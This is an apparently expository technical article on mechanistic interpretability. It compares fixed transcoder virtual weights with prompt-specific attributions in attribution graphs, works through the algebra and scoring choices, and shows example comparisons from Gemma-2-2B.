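# How well dataset-wide feature connections predict prompt-specific attributions

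## Fixed connections and prompt attributions between features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts and describing how those parts affect one another. In large language models, the parts are now often sparse features, which are directions in the model's internal activity. Each feature is active on few words and often represents something recognisable, such as Polish surnames. The connection between two features can be measured in two ways. The first uses only the trained weights, so it gives the same number for every text. The second measures how much one feature contributed to the other when the model ran on a particular prompt. How well the first measure predicts the second is only partly known, and it matters to anyone who hopes to understand a model without examining it one prompt at a time.

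### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several "heads", and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps at layer *l* as

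$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

Each step adds to the vector at a token position rather than replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components.

An MLP works on one token position at a time, while attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of scores that determine how much the current position draws on itself and on each earlier position. The head also multiplies what it draws by the OV matrix, which is the same for every text, but the scores depend on the text in a strongly non-linear way.

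Explaining an MLP neuron by neuron tends to work poorly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider network to re-express the model's activity in units that are mostly inactive. The best-known design is the sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the activity at one point in the model.

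Sparse autoencoders give readable features, but they make the connections between features hard to study. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that when one autoencoder describes the activity before an MLP and another describes the activity after it, the effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on the derivative of the MLP. This derivative changes with the input, so no single number describes the connection for all inputs.

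### Transcoders

A transcoder gets round this by standing in for the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The encoder vector is the direction the feature reads from the residual stream. The feature's activation is the dot product of this vector with the stream, plus a bias, with negative results set to zero by ReLU. The feature then writes its decoder vector, scaled by the activation, back to the stream. Training penalises both the squared error of the output and the total activation, so the transcoder learns to approximate the MLP's output with few features active at once.

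Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the model's vectors have entries. For Pythia-410M, a small open model, that makes 32,768 features at a layer, and in one of these transcoders about 44 were active on an average token. They tried to interpret 50 random features from that transcoder and 50 from a comparable autoencoder, without knowing which of the two each feature came from. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, so the change of design did not seem to make features harder to interpret.

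In this original, per-layer design, a feature writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their method at the AI company Anthropic on a different one, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ therefore sums over features from all layers up to it:

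$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. The attraction is shorter explanations. Per-layer transcoders often contain a chain of near-identical features, one per layer, each passing the same concept to the next, and a CLT can fold such a chain into one feature. The price is a great many more decoder parameters. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average token activated 88.

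Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders remain in use. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the open Qwen-3 models using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. They note that cross-layer transcoders are generally sparser at a given level of error, but take more resources to train and more memory to run.

### The virtual weight and the factorisation

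The fixed connection between two features is their virtual weight. For per-layer transcoders it is one dot product, between the decoder vector of the source feature *s* and the encoder vector of a target feature *t* in a later layer:

$$V_{st} = f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}.$$

If the source writes in much the same direction as the target reads, the weight is large and positive. If the directions oppose each other, it is negative, and the source pushes the target towards inactivity. For a CLT, the source has written several times before the target reads, so Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors in between:

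$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{\,t} \Big\rangle.$$

For a source at layer 3 and a target at layer 6, the sum covers the decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5. It excludes the layer-6 vector because the target reads the residual stream before the layer-6 MLP adds to it.

What has this to do with a particular prompt? Dunefsky and colleagues derive the link for per-layer transcoders in a few lines. Start with a target feature that is active, so that the ReLU can be ignored. Apart from a constant bias, its activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the dot product splits into one term for each earlier component. Now take the term for an earlier MLP and put the transcoder in the MLP's place. The transcoder's output is itself a sum, of decoder vectors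 times activations, so the term splits again, into one piece per feature:

$$\underbrace{z_s(x)}_{\text{input-dependent}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\big)}_{\text{input-invariant}}.$$

In the Dunefsky factorisation, a source feature's contribution to a target feature is the source's activation on that token multiplied by a fixed virtual weight. With a virtual weight of 0.3, the source contributes 0.6 on a token where its activation is 2, and 3 where its activation is 10. It contributes nothing where it is inactive, however large the weight.

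The formula has become standard. *Circuit Insights* (2025) restates it with the same two labels, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for models that process images. Its derivation assumes that the target is active. In *Metonymic Circuits*, where the transcoders keep only the *k* largest activations, the target must be among those *k*. The transcoder must also approximate the MLP well, because the derivation substitutes one for the other. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each part of a layer, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat that rescaling as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the activations. Finally, the formula covers only what the source contributes along the residual stream at its own token position. Contributions through an attention head need a further term, which contains the attention score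 and so changes with the text.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution is how much one active feature contributes to another's input on a given prompt, summed over every route that does not pass through a third feature. An attribution graph collects all the attributions behind one output. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes as "DAG".

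To build the graph, researchers first run the model normally and record all its activity on the prompt. They then replace each MLP with its transcoder reconstruction and add back the error, which is whatever the transcoder missed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) defines this error for per-layer transcoders as the MLP's output minus the transcoder's. The error enters the graph as a node that can feed later features but has no inputs and no interpretation.

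Next, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the recorded run. They call the result a local replacement model. It reproduces the original outputs exactly on this prompt, and its only remaining non-linearity is the features' activation function. Exact outputs do not guarantee the same mechanism, though. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

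With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier activations, and each edge of the graph is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{\,s \to \ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the local derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. The Jacobian $J_{\ell}$ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's token position and layer $\ell$ carries through to where the target reads. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that the sum is there because a cross-layer feature writes to several MLP outputs, each of which may influence the target. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term.

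In practice, researchers compute these edges with backward passes instead of multiplying the matrices out. Hanna and Ameisen place the target's encoder vector at the point where the target takes its input, as if it were a gradient, and run the model backwards. At every earlier node, they take the dot product of the gradient that arrives there and the node's output vector. For a feature, the output vector is its decoder vector times its activation, and for an error node it is the error itself. One backward pass gives every edge into one target. They still limit the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, and a graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

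The edges into a feature add up to its total input, apart from biases, so the graph accounts for all of each feature's activity on the prompt. In the acronym example, features active on the word "Analytics" feed features that promote an A in the right place, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". The link from "Analytics" to the output position connects two different tokens, so it has to pass through attention heads. The two features also have a virtual weight, like any such pair, but it doesn't contribute to that edge. When the source and target share a token position, the edge combines the virtual weight's contribution with any input that passes through attention heads.

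### Two meanings of "virtual weight"

The literature uses "virtual weight" for two different things. Yang and colleagues apply it to the local derivative $w_{s \to t}$, which includes the frozen Jacobian. Ameisen and colleagues call the same quantity a "(virtual) weight" when they define the graph's edges, but they use the term for the fixed dot product when they discuss connections across all prompts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, reserve it for fixed products of the model's matrices.

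Attributions equal activation times "virtual weight" by definition if the term is used as Yang and colleagues use it, but often not if it means the fixed dot product. From here on, "virtual weight" means only the fixed dot product.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Does it change with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | Source decoder vector (summed over layers for a CLT) · target encoder vector | No |
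| Local derivative | The same vectors with the frozen Jacobian between them | Yes, with attention patterns and normalisation |
| Attribution | Source activation × local derivative | Yes, and also with the source's activation |

### Why a global account would be worth more

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, and Dunefsky and colleagues show that this can leave open how the same features interact on other prompts. Suppose an experiment on a single text shows that a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature. The experiment doesn't establish whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature is active on some texts where the later one is not. More graphs would help, but only for the texts someone thought to include. Averaging over many texts hides what mattered on each one.

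Analysing a network's fixed weights could explain how its features interact on every prompt. Turner and colleagues describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the most ambitious form of interpretability requires this kind of global analysis. Ameisen and colleagues call globally valid connections the field's "North Star" and say that their own attribution graphs fall short of it.

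Olah and colleagues say they built graphs for single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights, which are virtual weights that exist only because many features share few dimensions, and which do nothing useful for the model. The number of connections makes the problem worse. Ten million features spread over 17 layers form tens of trillions of source–target pairs, so a researcher can only look at the top of some ranking, which is of little use if the ranking is full of irrelevant weights.

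The usefulness of virtual weights therefore depends on whether they rank the inputs to a feature in the same order as the attributions on real text do. It also depends on how much of the attribution travels directly along the residual stream, where the virtual weight applies, and how much comes through attention heads or from error nodes. Both are measurable, and both may vary with the number of layers between the two features and with the size of the dictionary, the transcoder's full set of features.

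## When the two quantities must agree and when they can differ

Algebra partly determines how well virtual weights can predict attributions. The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of its inputs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives two natural scores for each input: its learned coefficient, which is the same for every case, and that coefficient multiplied by the input's value, which varies between cases. These scores can rank the inputs differently without either ranking being wrong. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the example of two investments, the first returning 1.05 per unit invested and the second 10. The second is the better place for the next unit, but if someone has put 100 units into the first and 1 into the second, the first has produced 105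 of the 115 units returned.

A virtual weight is like the coefficient, and an attribution is like the coefficient times the value. However, an attribution can also include contributions that pass through attention heads.

### The routes inside one edge

Ameisen and colleagues divide the paths by which a source influences a target into three kinds. On a residual-direct path, the source writes to the residual stream and the target reads from it at the same token position. On an attention-direct path, one or more attention heads transport what the source wrote before the target reads it. An indirect path runs through some other feature, and the attribution graph represents it as a chain of edges. A single edge is therefore the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct contributions. Hanna and Ameisen also include routes through the heads' OV matrices in a feature's direct effect, so the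 virtual weight can entirely omit an effect that they call direct.

Consider a per-layer transcoder feature in layer 3 with decoder vector $d$, and a target in layer 5 with encoder vector $e$, both at the same token position. Between the writing and the reading, the attention parts of layers 4 and 5 act on the stream. Once their patterns are frozen, each acts on the source's vector as a fixed matrix, $H_4$ or $H_5$, which is the sum over heads of the attention score times the OV matrix. Attention adds its output to what is already in the stream, so it multiplies the source's vector by $I + H$, where $I$ is the identity. The target receives, per unit of source activation,

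$$e \cdot (I+H_5)(I+H_4)\,d \;=\; e\cdot d \;+\; e\cdot H_4 d \;+\; e\cdot H_5 d \;+\; e\cdot H_5 H_4 d.$$

The first term is the virtual weight. The other three are attention-direct terms. One passes through a head in layer 4, one through a head in layer 5, and one through a head in each. The MLP of layer 4 does not appear because the calculation holds its output constant. The source's effects on features in layer 4 are counted in other edges.

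Ameisen and colleagues give the general version. They expand the frozen Jacobian $J$ into a sum over all paths from source to target, where each step of a path is either a residual step (the identity) or an attention step (an attention score times an OV matrix). Only the path made up entirely of residual steps yields the virtual weight. For a CLT, the same expansion applies to each decoder vector that the source writes before the target reads. Writing $n_t$ for the frozen normalisation factor in front of the target, an edge between two features at one token position is

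$$A_{s\to t} \;=\; n_t\, a_s \Big( V_{st} + \sum_{p} \alpha_p\, V^{(p)}_{st} \Big).$$

The sum runs over the paths $p$ that use at least one head. $V^{(p)}_{st}$ is the source's decoder vector, multiplied by the OV matrices on the path and dotted with the target's encoder vector. It is also fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues note, so attention-direct paths have virtual weights too. But the multiplier $\alpha_p$, the product of the attention scores along the path and any normalisation in front of the heads, changes with the text and differs from path to path. The number of paths also multiplies with each layer between the source and the target.

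If the source is at an earlier token than the target, as "Analytics" is in the acronym example, no path consists only of residual steps, so $V_{st}$ drops out of the formula.

For features at the same token, the attention terms are more limited than they look. Heads in an ordinary language model draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so information that leaves a token cannot come back to it. The only attention-direct paths between two features at one position use heads that attend to that position itself. A head that puts all its weight on earlier words adds nothing. (Vision transformers and image generators generally let heads look in every direction, and there the restriction fails.)

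In some models, certain edges have no attention term. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the Pythia models compute attention and the MLP in parallel, from the same input. A target one layer above its source therefore reads the source's output from the residual stream before any later attention head can act on it. For these edges, the attribution equals the activation times the virtual weight, up to the normalisation factor.

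Both the weight and the attribution leave out any effect a source has on where the heads attend, because freezing the attention patterns removes it. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by altering attention patterns. Weights and attributions could agree perfectly and still miss such effects.

### Everything that feeds one target

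Together with a constant for the biases, the edges into a target add up to its preactivation, which is its input before the activation function is applied:

$$h_t \;=\; \sum_{\text{features}} A_{s\to t} \;+\; \sum_{\text{embeddings}} A_{s\to t} \;+\; \sum_{\text{errors}} A_{s\to t} \;+\; b_t.$$

This equality is exact. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) stresses that, for a given input, OV circuits and transcoders form a linear graph without linearly approximating any non-linear function. Ameisen and colleagues give a shorter formula, which omits the constant $b_t$ and uses the local derivative $w_{s\to t}$ where it should use the edge $A_{s\to t}$. In *DifFRACT*, a paper on image generation, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) include all the terms. They combine the target's encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders and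 the constant outputs of attention into one number. Before pruning, the attributions sum to exactly the preactivation minus this number. Because they decompose the preactivation rather than the activation, the equality also holds for inactive targets.

The terms differ in how predictable they are. A token's embedding is added to the residual stream without being scaled by a feature activation. Dunefsky and colleagues use this to compute a "de-embedding", the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding. Apart from normalisation, this fixed score equals the residual-direct attribution. For one early feature of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of mostly Polish surnames.

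An error node has no virtual weight because its vector changes with the prompt. Errors and biases could supply most of a target's input even if the virtual weights ranked the feature inputs perfectly. The accuracy of the ranking and the share of the input that comes from features therefore need separate measurements.

### When the ranking carries over

The residual-direct part of each edge into a given target is $n_t a_s V_{st}$. The normalisation factor $n_t$ is positive, and the source's activation $a_s$ is never negative under ReLU, so the residual-direct attribution of an active source must have the same sign as its virtual weight $V_{st}$. Active sources with positive weights therefore rank above those with negative weights, whatever their activations.

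The normalisation factor also preserves the order of inputs to a single target. These inputs all pass through the same normalisation just before the target reads them, and multiplying every entry of a list by one positive number leaves the order unchanged. However, LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, also subtracts the vector's mean and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. These operations are fixed, but they change dot products, so the order can change if the virtual weight doesn't include them. This matters for the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues and of Hanna and Ameisen, which read the MLP's input after normalisation but write to the stream before the next one. The order could also change if a model normalised each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, because sources in different layers would then have different factors.

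What about two sources whose weights are both positive? Suppose source 1 has the larger weight. It keeps its place above source 2 on the residual-direct path exactly when

$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} > \frac{V_{2t}}{V_{1t}}.$$

A source with a weight of 0.5 stays ahead of one with a weight of 0.2 unless the second source's activation is more than 2.5 times as high. Equal activations preserve the whole order, but the order can also survive unequal ones. If no two activations differ by more than a factor of 3, every pair of positive weights that differ by more than a factor of 3 will keep its order. Weights therefore predict the ranking better when they are more spread out than the activations. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* reports a heavy-tailed distribution of activations in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Most active features are only weakly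 active, and a few are very strongly active. This suggests that weights alone may predict the ranking poorly, though the evidence comes from an image model and pools features that feed different targets.

The rankings by weight and by attribution can differ more drastically when a source is inactive, because its attribution is then always zero. An inactive source ranks below every source with a positive attribution, even if its weight is large and positive, and above every source with a negative attribution, even if its weight is large and negative.

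Attention can make even the signs of the two quantities differ. An edge with a positive virtual weight is negative if its attention terms have a negative sum of larger magnitude. Two sources keep their order only if the gap between their residual-direct contributions is larger than any opposing gap between their attention-direct contributions. The algebra does not bound the attention terms, so how often they reorder inputs has to be measured.

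*Metonymic Circuits* avoids the problem by leaving attention out and using the Dunefsky factorisation as the edge. These edges can differ from the virtual weights only because of the activations, so they give no evidence about how much attention changes the ranking. The paper also averages activations over all patches of an image before computing the edges, so an edge can connect two features that are never active on the same patch, even though the true residual-direct contribution between them would be zero.

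### Models in which the direct term also changes

So far, the virtual weight has been constant. This requires a plain residual stream, in which each layer's output is added and then carried forward unchanged, and several recent designs don't use one.

Mazur and colleagues study FLUX.1, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over a series of denoising steps. It multiplies each MLP's output by a gate before adding it to the stream. The gate is a vector with one entry per dimension, and it depends on the denoising step and on the text prompt. The contribution of a source feature is

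$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \,\big(g \odot \text{gate}\big)^{\top} f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s},$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation, $g$ is the gradient arriving from the target and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Mazur and colleagues call everything after $z_s$ the "virtual weight", but they note that it depends on the recorded run. Even with attention set aside, it has no single value for all inputs.

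Because the gate acts on each dimension separately, it can change a connection's sign as well as its size. For example, a decoder vector (1, 1) and an encoder vector (1, −0.5) have a dot product of 0.5. A gate of (0.2, 1) shrinks the first dimension and changes the result to −0.3, so a connection that looks excitatory from the weights is inhibitory on that input. For a fixed denoising step and prompt, the gate is constant over all positions in the image, so weights computed for that step and prompt would still be usable at all of them.

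Some new language models replace the plain sum in a gentler way. In Attention Residuals, the input to a layer is a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathbf{a}_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the output of layer $i$ (or the embedding, for $i=0$) and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax, a function that produces positive numbers adding up to 1. They depend on the current token. A researcher would have to freeze them along with the attention patterns, and a residual-direct attribution would become $a_s\,\alpha_{l,i}\,V_{st}$, up to normalisation. Signs survive, since the weights are positive. So does the order of sources within one layer, which share a weight. Sources in different layers can change places from one token to the next. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language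 model that uses a cheaper variant, in which the outputs of eight successive layers accumulate into one block before weighting. Its layers are attention parts and MLP-type parts counted separately. Once a block is complete, all the sources inside it share a factor.

Hyper-connections split the residual pathway into several parallel streams. Gates set how much each part of a layer reads from and writes to each stream, and another step mixes information between streams. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) measured the coefficient that connects each earlier part to each later one in two models with four streams, on 262,144 token occurrences. It had to evaluate the coefficient token by token, and it reports the largest absolute value for each pair. In a plain residual stream, every coefficient would be 1.

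Trained models may not use all of this freedom. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose pathway also has four streams, and found only modest mixing, mostly in the early layers. In layers 22 to 42, the pathway mostly carries each stream forward separately. But the parts of the model still read from and write to changing subsets of streams, so the coefficient between a source and a target can still vary even when mixing is light.

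### A worked example

Suppose one target feature in an ordinary language model has five candidate sources, all in earlier layers and at the target's own token position. The normalisation factor is 1, and we ignore embeddings and biases. Source E also reaches the target through heads that attend to the current token.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation | Residual-direct part | Attention-direct part | Attribution |
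|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| D | −0.3 | 4 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| E | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Error node | none | none | none | none | 0.5 |

The target's input is 3.85. From highest to lowest, the sources rank A, B, C, E, D by virtual weight and C, E, B, A, D by attribution.

The usual way to compare two orderings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties it is

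$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. Over all five sources the squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 0.1. Leaving out A, which is inactive, raises it to 0.4.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from E. Without the 1.5 that E contributes through attention, the correlation over the four active sources would be 0.8. Only B and C would still be in the wrong order, because C's activation is five times B's while its weight is two fifths of B's. If the activations were also equal, the correlation would be 1.

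### Choosing how to score the agreement

The numbers above depend on decisions that have nothing to do with the model. The same problem arises in research on explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes six measures of how well two explanations agree, all of which can compare a list of weights with a list of attributions. One is rank correlation, and another is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both lists, which in the example is 5 of 10 for all the sources and 4 of 6 for the active ones. The other four use only the top $k$ entries of each list. One of these measures how many entries the lists share, and the other three measure how many shared entries also agree in rank, in sign, or in both.

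The choice of which sources to compare matters most. Including every source in a sparse dictionary makes rank correlation nearly useless, because almost every attribution is exactly zero. On an average token in the largest 18-layer CLT, only 88 of 10 million features are active. Under the usual treatment of ties, even weights that ranked every active source correctly would score only about 0.005. Restricting the comparison to active sources gives a usable number, but it is an easier test, because it measures only whether the weights identify what matters once the active sources are known. Someone who has only the weights doesn't know which sources will be active, which is why including them all seems fair.

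Pruned graphs are riskier to use because pruning selects sources by attribution, which the weights are meant to predict. Yang and colleagues drop edges with negligible attribution. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 500. In the example, dropping every source with an absolute attribution below 1.1 would leave C, D and E, with a correlation of 1. Keeping only positive edges, as *Metonymic Circuits* does, would leave B, C and E, with a correlation of −0.5.

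Ranking by absolute value instead of signed value can reverse the conclusion. Over the four active sources, it lowers the correlation from 0.4 to −0.8. The order by size of weight is B, D, C, E, and the order by size of attribution is C, E, D, B. The signed correlation is higher because D comes last on both signed lists, and residual-direct edges always keep the sign of the weight. Matching signs therefore account for part of a positive signed correlation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks inputs by absolute value when it selects the top $k$, which suits a researcher who wants the most important connections of either sign. Signed values suit one who wants to know what activates a feature. If a study reports only one of the two correlations, readers can't infer the other from it.

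Pooling many targets into one correlation can also mislead. Suppose two sources have activations of 20 and 5, and weights into a target of 0.1 and 0.2. Their attributions are 2 and 1, so the source with the smaller weight has the larger attribution. A second target's encoder vector points in the same direction but is ten times as long. The weights become 1 and 2 and the attributions 20 and 10, so the order is again reversed. Within each target the correlation is −1, but over all four pairs it is 0.6. The pooled figure mainly reflects the lengths of the encoder vectors. Pooling also brings back the normalisation factors, which differ between targets and between prompts. Someone who wants to know which sources drive a given feature needs a separate score for each target, averaged afterwards.

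A similar problem affects the sources, and scoring within one target does not remove it. Doubling a ReLU feature's decoder vector while halving its encoder vector and bias leaves the transcoder's output unchanged. The feature's activation halves and its outgoing virtual weights double, but its attributions stay the same. Mazur and colleagues fix the scale by resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. Ameisen and colleagues train their CLT with a penalty on the product of decoder length and activation, which does not favour one scale over another. In the example, rescaling C to a weight of 2 and an activation of 1 would raise the correlation over the active sources from 0.4 to 0.8 without changing what the model computes. A comparison of raw weights therefore needs a stated convention for decoder length. Multiplying each weight by a typical activation also removes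 the ambiguity, and expected residual attribution (ERA) does something close to this over a dataset.

Researchers usually look only at the top of a ranking, so the overlap of the top $k$ is often a more useful measure. In the example, A and B have the two largest weights, while C and E have the two largest attributions. The overlap is therefore zero, even though the signed correlation is positive. If only active sources are ranked, the overlap is one out of two. These figures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If 88 sources are active, a random choice of 20 will contain, on average, about 23% of the true top 20. With millions of candidates, chance overlap is almost zero, so even a few matches are informative.

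We can conclude little from a modest correlation between weights and attributions without also checking how well the source's activation, the other factor in the product, correlates with them. Over all five sources, the activations correlate with the signed attributions at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the weights. Over the four active sources, the activations correlate at only 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the weights. With absolute values, the correlations are 0.4 for the activations and −0.8 for the weights.

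Ameisen and colleagues used an activation baseline for a different purpose, to test how well attribution graphs predict the effect of removing a feature. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's total influence through the graph predicted the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output, and both did better than its activation. In a related test, they found a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of removing the first. This correlation does not involve the fixed virtual weights. It is also mainly a test of longer chains because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, an intervention with attention patterns frozen is almost bound to confirm a direct edge between two features.

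Each route's share of the total absolute attribution is the natural summary of how much of the input travels by that route, which rank measures don't capture. In the example, the residual-direct parts come to 4.25 (68%), the attention-direct part to 1.5 (24%) and the error to 0.5 (8%). Ameisen and colleagues use the same kind of scaling when they prune, dividing the absolute inputs to each node by their sum.

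Inputs that cancel distort these shares. B and D together change the target's input by only −0.2, yet they make up 35% of the absolute total. Adding two more active sources with residual-direct attributions of 5 and −5 would raise the residual-direct share from 68% to 88% while leaving the target's input at 3.85. Shares of the net input avoid this problem. In the original example they are 48% residual-direct, 39% attention and 13% error, and adding the extra pair would not change them. But net shares can become extreme when the net input is small. If D's activation were 14 instead of 4, the residual-direct share would be −135% and the attention share 176%.

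The measured size of an edge also depends on how finely it is broken down. An edge with values of 3 along the residual stream and −2.9 through attention counts as 5.9 if the two routes enter separately, and as 0.1 if they are combined first. Mazur and colleagues add up a feature's attributions over all image positions to make their graphs readable, and they warn that this can hide cancellation between positions. They also show that the decoder bias can be grouped with either the constants or the error nodes. The two choices are mathematically equivalent but give different error shares, so error shares from two studies are comparable only if both put the bias in the same place.

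## Side-by-side comparisons for single features

The most direct way to test whether weights and attributions agree is to pick one target feature and list the sources with the largest virtual weights into it, then run the model on a prompt that activates the feature and check whether the same sources have the largest attributions. This is easy to do once but slow to repeat, because someone usually has to read the attribution graph. *CRaFT* (2026), a paper on finding the features behind a model's refusals, notes that circuit tracing has mainly dealt with individual prompts or with circuits that people inspected by hand.

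### A feature for the word "all"

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia and colleagues show the two kinds of graph side by side for one feature of Gemma-2-2B, an open 26-layer model from Google. The feature, L20F8684 (feature 8684 in the layer 20 transcoder), is active on variants of the word "all". They drew one graph from the weights alone, using their own method, WeightLens. For the other, they ran the prompt "The team completed all" through Circuit Tracer, an open-source program that builds attribution graphs.

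L20F8684 has strong connections from L16F4888 and L18F8684 in both the dataset-wide graph and the prompt graph. L18F8684 and L20F8684 are separate features despite the shared number, because each layer has its own dictionary. Both graphs also have a connection from L0F1735 to L18F8684. The prompt graph has additional edges that depend on the earlier words of the sentence and would differ in another sentence.

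The match is weaker for token embeddings. WeightLens scores every token with the de-embedding that Dunefsky and colleagues used for GPT-2 small. For L20F8684, the highest-scoring tokens include "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which have no evident connection with "all" and do not activate the feature when they appear in the input. Yet on the prompt, the largest contribution to L20F8684 comes from the embedding of "all" (+8.91), followed by L18F8684 (+8.03). The strongest weights identified only the second of these inputs.

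Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that embedding scores alone are not a reliable guide to what activates a feature. Part of the mismatch arises because the two lists rank different things. The embedding scores cover Gemma's whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, but only one token can occupy a given position. The token "all" could be far down that list and still make the largest contribution on this prompt, because every token above it is absent. The +8.91 also includes any contribution the embedding made through attention heads, which the embedding score leaves out. The published comparison does not separate that contribution from the embedding's direct one, so it doesn't show how much each explanation matters.

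Neither explanation accounts for why "Penh" fails to activate the feature when it is present. Its direct contribution should then be among the largest any token can make, up to normalisation, so the target's other inputs must cancel that contribution or leave the total too low. A high fixed score can therefore be a poor guide to when the target is active, even if the input does push the target upwards.

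The weights predict the attributions much better for L18F8684. The feature's top-scoring tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt, the embedding of "all" contributes the most (+60.67), followed by L0F1735 (+8.39), and both are among the sources with the strongest weights.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the pair to illustrate two ways a feature can come to respond to a word. They describe L18F8684 as responding to the word's embedding and L20F8684 as responding to strong input from L18F8684. In their own figures, though, the embedding contributes slightly more to L20F8684 than L18F8684 does. They also say they cannot guarantee that the shared connections would appear in every context containing "all".

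### Large weights that are hard to interpret

Other features in the same model have strong connections that make little sense. L21F199 activates mainly on mentions of insects that live on plants, especially their larvae. One of the strongest weights into it comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Other strong sources respond to a mixture of related and unrelated words, so a list of the largest weights would give a confusing picture of what the feature does.

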